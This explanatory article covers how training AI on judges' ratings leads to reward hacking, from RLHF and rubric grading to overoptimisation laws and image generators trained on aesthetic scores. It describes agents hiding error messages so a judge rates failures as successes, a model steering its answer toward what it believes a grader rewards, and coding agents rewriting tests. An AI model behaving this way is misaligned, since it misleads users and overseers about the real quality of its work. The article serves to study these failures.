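# Training AI on how results look to a judge

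## What does it mean to train for how results look?

Many AI systems are trained using a judge's ratings. The system produces something (an answer, a picture, a computer program), the judge rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what the judge rated highly. The judge can be a person, a second AI model that predicts what people will prefer, or an AI grader working through a list of criteria. In each case, the system learns to produce what looks good to that judge, which is often but not always close to what the developers wanted.

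An early example comes from 2017, when the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind were testing a way to train machines by showing people short video clips of a machine's behaviour and asking which clip was better. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, reports that the robot instead held its manipulator in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which made it look as if it had a grip. The evaluators saw a flat picture, in which a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around one. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues so that the evaluators could easily see how far away things were.

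### The training loop

The 2017 paper behind that post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, sets out the full procedure. The procedure builds on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more of it. The paper added a practical way to get the reward from people.

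The machine starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If clips A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that the person picks A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because they make mistakes even on easy pairs. The machine then trains on the reward model's scores, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour.

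The reward model saves human time. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to rate. With a reward model, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons between pairs of clips. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare two clips consistently than to score them consistently.

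Developers of language models use the same loop with written answers instead of clips, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting behaviour. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant way to fit these models to human preferences. Human choices are still part of the process at the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, lists preference selection among the jobs the company gives crowd workers.

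One complaint about RLHF is that a single score doesn't show why an answer earned it. Rubric grading responds to this by using a list of weighted criteria for each question. An AI grader, called the verifier, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reward by adding the weights of the good criteria the answer meets and the bad ones it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a medical question might assign 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to warning of a side effect, and minus 2 to recommending an outdated treatment. An answer that names the drug but omits both the warning and the outdated treatment earns 5 + 2 = 7 of the 10 possible points, a reward of 0.7.

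All of these scores are proxy rewards, which are numbers that training maximises in place of the quality the developers care about. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. The proxy depends on the rubric and also on the person or model that applies it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, varied the AI judge, and found that the choice of judge meaningfully changed the resulting model.

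### Why developers use judges

Software can check the final answer to some mathematics problems, and some code comes with tests. Most tasks have no such check. Christiano and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A simple function that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

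*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases of this. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Human judgement looks like a natural remedy for such failures because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, it is often easier to tell whether somebody has achieved an outcome than to specify it. A person watching the arm would have seen that the blocks weren't stacked.

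The case is even stronger for language. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that many language tasks have no single answer that a program could check. A health question, for example, can have dozens of acceptable answers, which differ in completeness, relevance and safety as well as factual accuracy. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) states that the vast majority of real-world tasks can't be verified automatically.

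So developers need judges, but judges have drawbacks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on short fiction and health questions, notes that human annotation is expensive, especially during training, and that learned reward models and fixed rubrics are both prone to reward hacking. These drawbacks don't make judge-based training a mistake, because the alternative for most of these tasks is a worse proxy or no training signal at all.

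### When the look is the goal and when it is only evidence

How much it matters that a system is trained for how its results look depends on what the developers wanted. A joke is meant to amuse its audience, so seeming funny to them is the goal. Code is meant to work, and although a reviewer's finding a program convincing is some evidence that it does, the program may still crash. Many goals are mixed. A summary should be both readable and accurate, but its reader can't judge the accuracy without checking the original.

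In the 2017 experiments, people judged both the backflip and the grasp by watching video. This worked for the backflip, because a simulated body that looks over a whole clip as if it is turning a backflip is almost certainly turning one. It failed for the grasp, because contact between a hand and an object depends on depth, which the video did not show. Short fiction and health advice differ in a similar way. Pleasing readers is most of what a story is for, but a health answer that pleases them may be dangerous.

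Even for jokes and stories, how good a result looks to a judge may differ from how good it is. Philosophers call a concept "response-dependent" if whether it applies to a thing depends on how that thing strikes people. According to the encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories*, Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989 for concepts such as red, where a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. Most people have a fair idea of what normal conditions are for colours, such as daylight and working eyes, but they are much less clear for humour or beauty. The reaction that counts could be that of the intended audience, of people with practised taste, or of whoever happened to take the rating job. One might also hold that a joke is funny if it merits laughter, whether or not anyone laughed.

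How long the judge thinks also matters. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds over an average comparison, which may be enough for a robot's gait. But a picture preferred after three seconds may not be one its owner would want on a wall for a year, and a flattering reply can please on first reading and annoy on the third. Training on quick reactions from one group of people can therefore miss the goal even when the goal is only to produce a reaction. This failure is milder than broken code but harder to demonstrate, because the researchers first have to say which reaction they wanted.

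### How experiments measure substance

To show that a system looks better than it is, an experimenter needs some measure of how good it is. If a perfect measure existed and were practical to use in training, the developers would presumably have trained on it. Researchers instead use a judge with more time, information or ability than the one that supplied the training signal. They use this judge's score, called the reference reward, to check the proxy but not to train the system.

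*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes true correctness from the rating a person gives in limited time, and that rating from the automatic stand-in used in training. A hurried person misses things, and the stand-in inherits the person's weaknesses and may add its own.

In the programming experiment, the training reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward was chosen because human evaluators in a pilot study checked programs mostly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The human judges in the main study had ten minutes per program. The reference was the full set of tests, on average 34 per problem, which other people had written without a time limit. For questions about long passages, the judges had three minutes to choose between two answers, and the reference was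 an answer that three to five readers had settled on without a time limit.

Where there are no tests and no agreed answers, the better-placed judge may be a panel of AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models against a single verifier, then had three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) re-grade the same answers on the same rubrics. They used the panel's unanimous verdict as their reference, which they describe as stronger than the single verifier but not as ground truth. The panel's members scored about 79 to 81 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders, which is roughly how well human graders agree with one another.

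Almost every result in the field is therefore a measured disagreement between two judges, together with a reason to trust one of them more. If the training judge and the reference panel both overrate long answers, training will lengthen the answers, both scores will rise, and the experiment will record an improvement. A gap between the two scores is decent evidence that something has gone wrong, but the lack of a gap is weaker evidence that all is well, especially when the two judges are similar models.

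Occasionally researchers have a firmer check than a judge's opinion. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games without showing them the score, so the researchers could use the score afterwards to check what the agents had learned. That worked because they had decided that points were the goal. They also taught an agent to drive level with the other cars in the racing game Enduro instead of overtaking them. No score measures that, so they had to watch the videos.

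### Three degrees of gaming a judge

A system can win unearned approval in quite different ways, and the differences affect what counts as evidence and what might help.

The simplest way to make results look better than they are is to produce features that the judge overrates. The judge may have all the relevant facts and still give too much weight to length, polish or an authoritative tone. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, lists tricks from legal writing such as Latin maxims that add no substance and real citations that do not support the point. A reward model can also be the judge that makes the mistake. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent trained to play the video game Pong, for which human feedback had stopped early in training. The reward model then had to score situations on which it had no feedback, and it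 scored some of them too high. The agent settled into hitting the ball back and forth without winning or losing a point, a problem that anybody watching would have spotted.

A judge can also have sound priorities but a false belief about what happened. (For an AI grader, "belief" is shorthand for whatever its verdict depends on being true.) The evaluators of the grasping robot were right to prefer grasping but wrong to think they were seeing it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a software example and develops it into a formal account of judging from partial observation. An assistant fails to install a program for a user and can redirect the error message to where the user will not see it. If the user takes a screen without errors as a good sign, the hidden failure gets a better rating than the visible one, and training on such ratings teaches the assistant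 to hide failures. An AI can give a judge a false belief without intending to deceive, because trial and error can produce a misleading camera angle just as it can produce a backflip.

In the remaining degree, the system acts on a representation of the judge, meaning that it has some information about what will grade it and what the grader rewards, and this information changes what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model, partway through its training, that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The paper calls this tendency reward-seeking and defines it by whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

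Both parts of that definition are needed. A model may represent its grader without gaming it. Anthropic screens its training runs for grader awareness, meaning reasoning about a grader or reward that will assess the work, and does not think that most of the cases it flags involve gaming. A model can also game a grader it doesn't represent at all, as in Højmark and colleagues' example of a model that adds a "skip" marker to difficult software tests out of narrow habit, with no reasoning about reward. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without putting them into words, which is why its method is to alter those beliefs and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

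Stronger claims about this kind of training require more evidence. We can show that a judge overrates some feature by comparing its scores with those of a better judge. To show that the judge holds a false belief, we also need evidence of what it thought had happened. To show that the model represents its judge, we need to examine the model's internals or intervene on them. Output that misleads people isn't enough to show that the model represented those people.

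*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases differently, by what the system exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning that lead to the same score, the evaluator's own biases, or the environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. It presents these as escalating stages that models move through as they become more capable and training pushes harder. The three degrees used here do not imply such a progression. An agent that rewrites its tests has given whoever reads the results a false belief, but that alone doesn't show whether it acted out of habit or had worked out what its grader would look at.

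## When does looking better stop meaning being better?

Training on a judge's ratings works as long as the outputs that look better to the judge are better. It can fail because the judge sees too little, or because the judge sees everything and still scores it wrongly. Lang and colleagues analyzed the first case mathematically. They kept the usual assumptions of RLHF theory, including a judge who values the right things and an unlimited supply of comparisons, and changed only what the judge can see. Any failure in their model therefore comes from the judge's restricted view.

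### A judge with a partial view

In the model, an AI system's actions move its surroundings through a sequence of states. Each sequence has a true return, G, which is its total value to the judge. The judge sees only observations of the sequence, such as the lines of a log file, and uses them to form a belief, B, which assigns a probability to each possible sequence. The judge then rates the observations by their expected return, G_obs, which is the average of G over the possible sequences, weighted by their probabilities under B.

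When the judge compares two sequences, the probability of picking one over the other follows the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, with expected returns in place of scores. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in expected return, so enough comparisons make it possible to work out the judge's expected return for each sequence, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. This recovers G if the judge sees everything, but G_obs if the judge sees only observations, and standard RLHF treats G_obs as if it were G.

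A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions. Its true worth, J, is the average of G over the sequences it produces, and J_obs is the average of G_obs over those sequences. Developers want a high J, but ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs.

### The hidden error message

Illustrative numbers show the difference this makes in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error. This version merges two of their examples, and the judge sees only the log. A successful installation is worth 6, and a failure that the log shows is worth −2. A failure whose error message the agent has hidden is worth −4, because the user has a broken program and doesn't know it. A successful installation normally adds nothing to the log, so a clean log can mean a success or a hidden failure. If a judge who sees a clean log assigns success a probability of 0.8, the clean log looks worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−4)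 = 4.

A hidden failure therefore looks worth 4 when it is really worth −4, and the judge rates it above an honest error message at −2. If the judge assigns probability b to success, a clean log looks worth 6b − 4(1 − b), or 10b − 4. This is more than −2 whenever b is above 0.2, so even a fairly skeptical judge would rate the hidden failure higher.

Because of the same belief, real successes look worth 4 when they are worth 6. The agent can correct this by writing a verbose log that proves the installation worked. A success then looks worth 5 instead of 4, but its true value falls from 6 to 5 because the user has to read the long log.

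The paper defines two errors to describe these cases. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. A hidden failure has an overestimation error of 8, and a quiet success has an underestimation error of 2. Averaging each error over everything a policy does makes it possible to compare policies:

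- A policy shows **deceptive inflation**, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and its J_obs is higher.
- It shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error is lower and its J is lower.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Overjustification is less obviously a failure, because it leaves the judge better informed. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan, but spends all of it proving how much work got done.

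If half of all installations succeed, the agent's four possible policies compare as follows.

| On success | On failure | True worth (J) | How it looks (J_obs) | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Shows the error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet | Hides the error | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Verbose | Shows the error | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbose | Hides the error | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |

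The policy that looks best is the worst of the four, and the policy that is best looks worst.

Making the judge more suspicious can stop the agent from hiding errors, but it can also cause harm. In the original version of the hidden-error example, a failed installation carries a penalty of 5, hiding the failure adds a penalty of r, and a silent log may also mean that the agent never tried. Training favours hiding errors if the judge, on seeing a silent log, puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r). Above that threshold, the agent stops hiding errors. But if the installation is so unlikely to succeed that the agent should not attempt it, a suspicious judge mistakes the silent log for a hidden failure. Training then favours an agent that attempts the installation, leaves any errors visible, and usually fails.

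### Why the best-looking policy fails in one of two ways

The paper's Theorem 4.5 generalises the example. It assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If one policy is best by J but not by J_obs, and another is best by J_obs but not by J, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

The proof starts by subtracting one error from the other. For any sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G, since at most one of the errors is above zero. Averaged over a policy, this difference equals J_obs − J. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J must grow. That can happen only if average overestimation rises or average underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because J_obs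 has gone up, and a fall in underestimation counts as overjustification because J has gone down. In the table, J_obs − J rises from −1 in the top row to 4 in the bottom row. Four of those five points come from extra overestimation and one from reduced underestimation.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't measure how much true value is lost, and it doesn't apply when the best-looking policy is also the best. A judge's mistakes don't always cause harm. In one of Lang and colleagues' smaller examples, the agent takes the best available action even though the judge overrates it. In another, the agent's action is better than it looks but still the wrong choice, because the judge would have confused the best action with a terrible one.

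### Correcting for what the judge believes

The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the judge knows the agent's policy, knows how the surroundings respond to each action, and reasons perfectly from the evidence. Suppose the judge knows that the agent hides every error and that half of its installations succeed. The judge then gives a clean log a 0.5 chance of success and values it at 1, which is the policy's true average value. The judge still can't tell which clean logs hide a failure, but its overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A judge who knew that much could work out the policy's value without reading any logs, and the judge would have to keep updating that knowledge because the policy changes throughout training.

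A less demanding approach is to leave the judge's beliefs alone and correct for them when learning from the ratings. Developers who knew B could treat each rating as a verdict on what the judge believed had happened. Theorem 5.2 shows that the comparisons would then determine the true return G up to a constant and a set of possible changes that the paper calls the ambiguity. A change belongs to this set if it averages to zero under every belief that the observations can give the judge, and if some assignment of rewards to states could produce it. If zero is the only such change, the comparisons determine G up to a constant.

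In the installation example, the ratings show that a clean log looks worth 4, but they don't settle the value of each outcome behind it. Values of 6 for a success and −4 for a hidden failure would explain the 4, but so would values of 3 and 8, because 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4. A learning system that settled on 3 and 8 would treat a hidden failure as the best possible outcome, even with a perfect model of the judge's beliefs. Further ratings can rule this out if the same states also appear in sequences that the judge can tell apart. In the paper's original examples, the ambiguity remains in the hidden-error one and disappears in the verbose-log one.

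Nobody will know a judge's beliefs exactly, but Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return. The bound on the error in the return depends on how clearly the judge's beliefs separate one possible return function from another, so it is loose when they barely do.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where the learning system was given the judge's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also constructed a case in which some return functions that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behaviour than maximising J_obs. Knowing the judge's beliefs is therefore useful but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

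The model assumes that judges assign probabilities to whole sequences of states, which real judges don't do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead uses beliefs about features, the general properties of an output that the judge cares about. The judge attaches a value to each feature and rates an output by how strongly each one seems to be present. The ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs, taken across all the observations, are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. Developers wouldn't need to know the exact beliefs if they had a broader model that could represent every return function and every pattern of feedback compatible with the true beliefs, and that had no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and their idea of building such models out of large AI models remains a proposal.

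### How realistic the model is

The model assumes that the judge weighs every possibility and calculates an expected value, which people don't do. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. One of their examples supports this view, because no way of rating what the judge sees leads training to select the best action. In the example, two outcomes look identical to the judge, and the agent can produce the worse one more reliably than the better one. If the judge rates them highly, training selects the action that leads to the worse outcome, and if the judge rates them poorly, training selects a third action that also isn't the best.

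A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares fully optimal policies. Developers train for a limited time, on limited data, and usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their final system therefore falls short of the best-looking policy, and the theorem doesn't establish what happens before training reaches that point.

The model also leaves out some ways of misleading a judge. In it, observations depend only on the state of the world, which excludes an agent that tells the judge how its own work went. Also, only what happens during the interaction has value. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on learning from hindsight, points out that people can also mispredict what will follow from an AI's advice. They can do so even after reading the whole conversation.

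### When the judge sees everything and still errs

A full view doesn't help a judge who can't interpret it. Lang and Forré mention a person who has a complete attempt at a mathematical proof but isn't competent to tell whether it is correct. A learned reward model is often in a similar position, since it receives the whole answer but may still score it wrongly.

Random error alone would not make optimisation harmful. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean will then, on average, be 2 points above the mean in quality. Choosing answers with higher scores therefore keeps raising quality, but by only half as much as the scores rise. Quality falls only if the errors get worse among the outputs that optimisation favours. Length is a typical example. If longer answers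 were usually better in the reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any in the data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed more labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, labelling the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model's score as the reference reward.

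They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average:

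- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α is the initial benefit of optimising, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both vary by method. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At that point quality has improved by 1.25. Further optimisation reduces it, and by d = 5 the whole gain is gone. The proxy reward continues to rise throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the decline.

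Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, having started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on drifting from the starting model acted much like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

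The experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so it measured how far a reward model departs from the labels it learned from, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work and gave the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. The failure that Lang and colleagues analyse lies entirely in this second, unmeasured gap. In practice the two gaps can add up, and a system's gold-model score might still be rising when its true quality has begun to fall.

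### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall has appeared in other settings. Some newer training methods learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods. It again used an AI judge, GPT-4, as the reference. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used a more reliable reference, the known answers to mathematics problems. As best-of-n sampling chose from more candidates, the share of correct answers rose and then fell.

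It is less clear whether an imperfect proxy always leads to this rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the pattern as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery under other conditions.

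The effect of the language model's size also remains open. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how alignment changes with scale, points out that the finding that size has only a weak effect comes from just two model sizes. It also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards, and that under direct preference methods a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimises less than one with 1 billion.

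Gao and colleagues also predicted that collecting fresh feedback during training would help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total movement d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round in a simulated benchmark, as the reward models got closer to the reference preferences. But the improvement per round shrinks, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey.

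The most substantial revision concerns data. The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which answers vary in quality according to a normal distribution. Let σ be the spread of that distribution, M the number of comparisons, p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and K the permitted KL divergence. The average gain in true quality can then be no more than

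σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula depends on M because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. About 2pM of those answers suit the prompt. The best one can do is find the best of these, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average.

More data therefore helps very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises its square root by only about 41%. The formula also implies that K, the amount of optimisation, should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

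Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They optimised by selecting or reweighting answers that a language model had already written. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on a language model that changes during training.

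### What decides whether looks and quality diverge

Only some of a judge's errors can mislead training, so the amount it misses is a poor guide on its own. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a judge that scores every output too high by the same amount. The scores still rank the outputs correctly, so choosing by them never lowers quality. Errors mislead training when they give some outputs higher scores than better ones. In the installation example, the judge's lack of information about the agent's commands matters because a clean log can hide a failure. If nothing could suppress an error message, the judge could reward the right behaviour with just as little information.

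It also matters how easily a system can produce what the judge overrates. An agent can hide an installation error with a short addition to one command, while fixing the installation might take hours. If faking a success took as much work as achieving one, training would be much less likely to favour the fake. For a language model, how easy a feature is to produce depends largely on how often the model already produces it before this training begins. A model can always write longer answers and use a more confident tone.

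*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined an extreme version of this. Suppose that one output in a million receives 1,000 points by mistake. A system that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.1, so a penalty on divergence would barely increase. This can happen when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 1,000-point mistake would be so improbable that making it 1% of the time would require a divergence of around 5,000. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can earn unlimited proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The two reward models they examined appeared to have light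 tails, which is mildly reassuring, but they warned that future ones might not.

The harder training pushes, the more of the available error a system finds, but strong optimisation isn't harmful in itself. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty on divergence lets true quality rise without limit. They doubted, though, that the errors of real reward models are unrelated to quality. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic about AI systems that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective in a complex world. Under the conditions they set out, extreme competence leads to catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour is safe and limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

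Developers therefore have to decide when to stop training, and they can't use the proxy reward to do so because it rises both before and after quality peaks. They need a reference judge that catches the flaws the training judge misses.

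## What happens when image generators are trained on aesthetic scores?

Pictures should be the easiest case for training on looks, since people mostly want them to look good. Anyone can also inspect the results. Since 2023, researchers have trained image generators on scores from many automatic judges of beauty. The pictures typically improve for a while, then become garish, repetitive or deformed while the score keeps rising.

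### How an aesthetic scorer works

Many of the early experiments used the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann released in 2022. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. People rated 176,000 images from 1 to 10. CLIP, a neural network already trained to match pictures with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers that summarises its content and style. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that these totals come as close as possible to the human ratings.

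The highest-rated images were mostly artworks, so a picture can score higher by resembling an artwork even if the user wanted a photograph. The predictor also receives the image without the user's text request, or prompt, so a beautiful picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a bus. According to *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), pushing such a score past a certain level can make the images stop matching their prompts.

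Later scorers such as HPSv2 and PickScore take the prompt into account. They are reward models trained on people's choices between images generated for the same prompt.

### How training raises the score

Most of the generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Black and colleagues treated each of the 50 steps as an action and the finished picture's score as the reward. Their algorithm generates 256 pictures, compares each score with the average for that prompt, and makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely.

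This works with any judge that returns a number. The aesthetic predictor is also a neural network, so Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, could calculate how a small change to any part of a picture would alter its score, and from that how to adjust the generator. Their method raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster.

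Developers often use the same drift penalty as for language models. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator. Without the penalty, a generator would get the highest average by producing the single best-scoring picture every time. With it, the ideal generator multiplies each picture's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a generator is equally likely to draw two pictures, which score 7 and 8. If β is 1, the ideal generator draws the higher-scoring picture 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, it draws the lower-scoring one less than once in 20,000 attempts. A one-point difference in score can therefore eliminate nearly all variety, even if people like both pictures.

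### The 2023 experiments

Black and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on aesthetic scores, using prompts that each named one of 45 common animals. The model began producing artistic drawings instead of naturalistic images. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. The new style also appeared in pictures of animals and everyday objects that the training prompts had not included.

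Black (2023), in a post also titled *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, noted that the generated images drifted towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings and took this to show what the predictor rated highly. But Black wrote in a footnote that the team had run the predictor incorrectly. The line drawings are therefore poor evidence about the taste of the people who rated the 176,000 images. They do show that training raises whatever number the software returns, even when a bug has affected it.

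Black also reported that in every task, including the aesthetic one, the generator eventually destroyed all meaningful content. In the paper's example, a generator rewarded for images that are hard to compress turned pictures of animals into noise. For the main results, the team looked through the saved versions of each generator and picked the last one before it began to deteriorate, so the published pictures look attractive partly because people chose when to stop.

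The decline was not always fast. In another test, the team trained on ImageReward, which scores images on human preference, and used the aesthetic predictor as a check. The aesthetic score fell within 25,000 scored images for one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", and the researchers did not consider the problem severe.

The researchers also tried a judge that could assess content. LLaVA, a model that takes images and text as input, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The original generator had never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", and training made pictures of such scenes much more faithful to the prompt. Nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like, though nobody had asked for that. They suggested that animals doing human activities usually appear as cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that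 LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

The same approach failed when the prompts specified a number of animals. The generator learned to write something resembling the request into the picture. One image showed eight turtles above the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA mistook such lettering for the requested number of animals, so the generator could earn the reward without drawing the right number. The reward was meant for the right thing, the number of animals, but LLaVA made an error about the picture that a person could have caught by counting.

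### Why the pictures become alike

Clark and colleagues found that aesthetic training first improved the images, but the generator then collapsed to producing very similar ones with high scores. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the scorer's units did not prevent this. Rewarding differences between images increased variety but lowered aesthetic scores and made the images look overly stylised. In a separate test, they trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as a check. Applying only a fraction of the trained change to the generator's parameters worked better there than stopping early or penalising drift.

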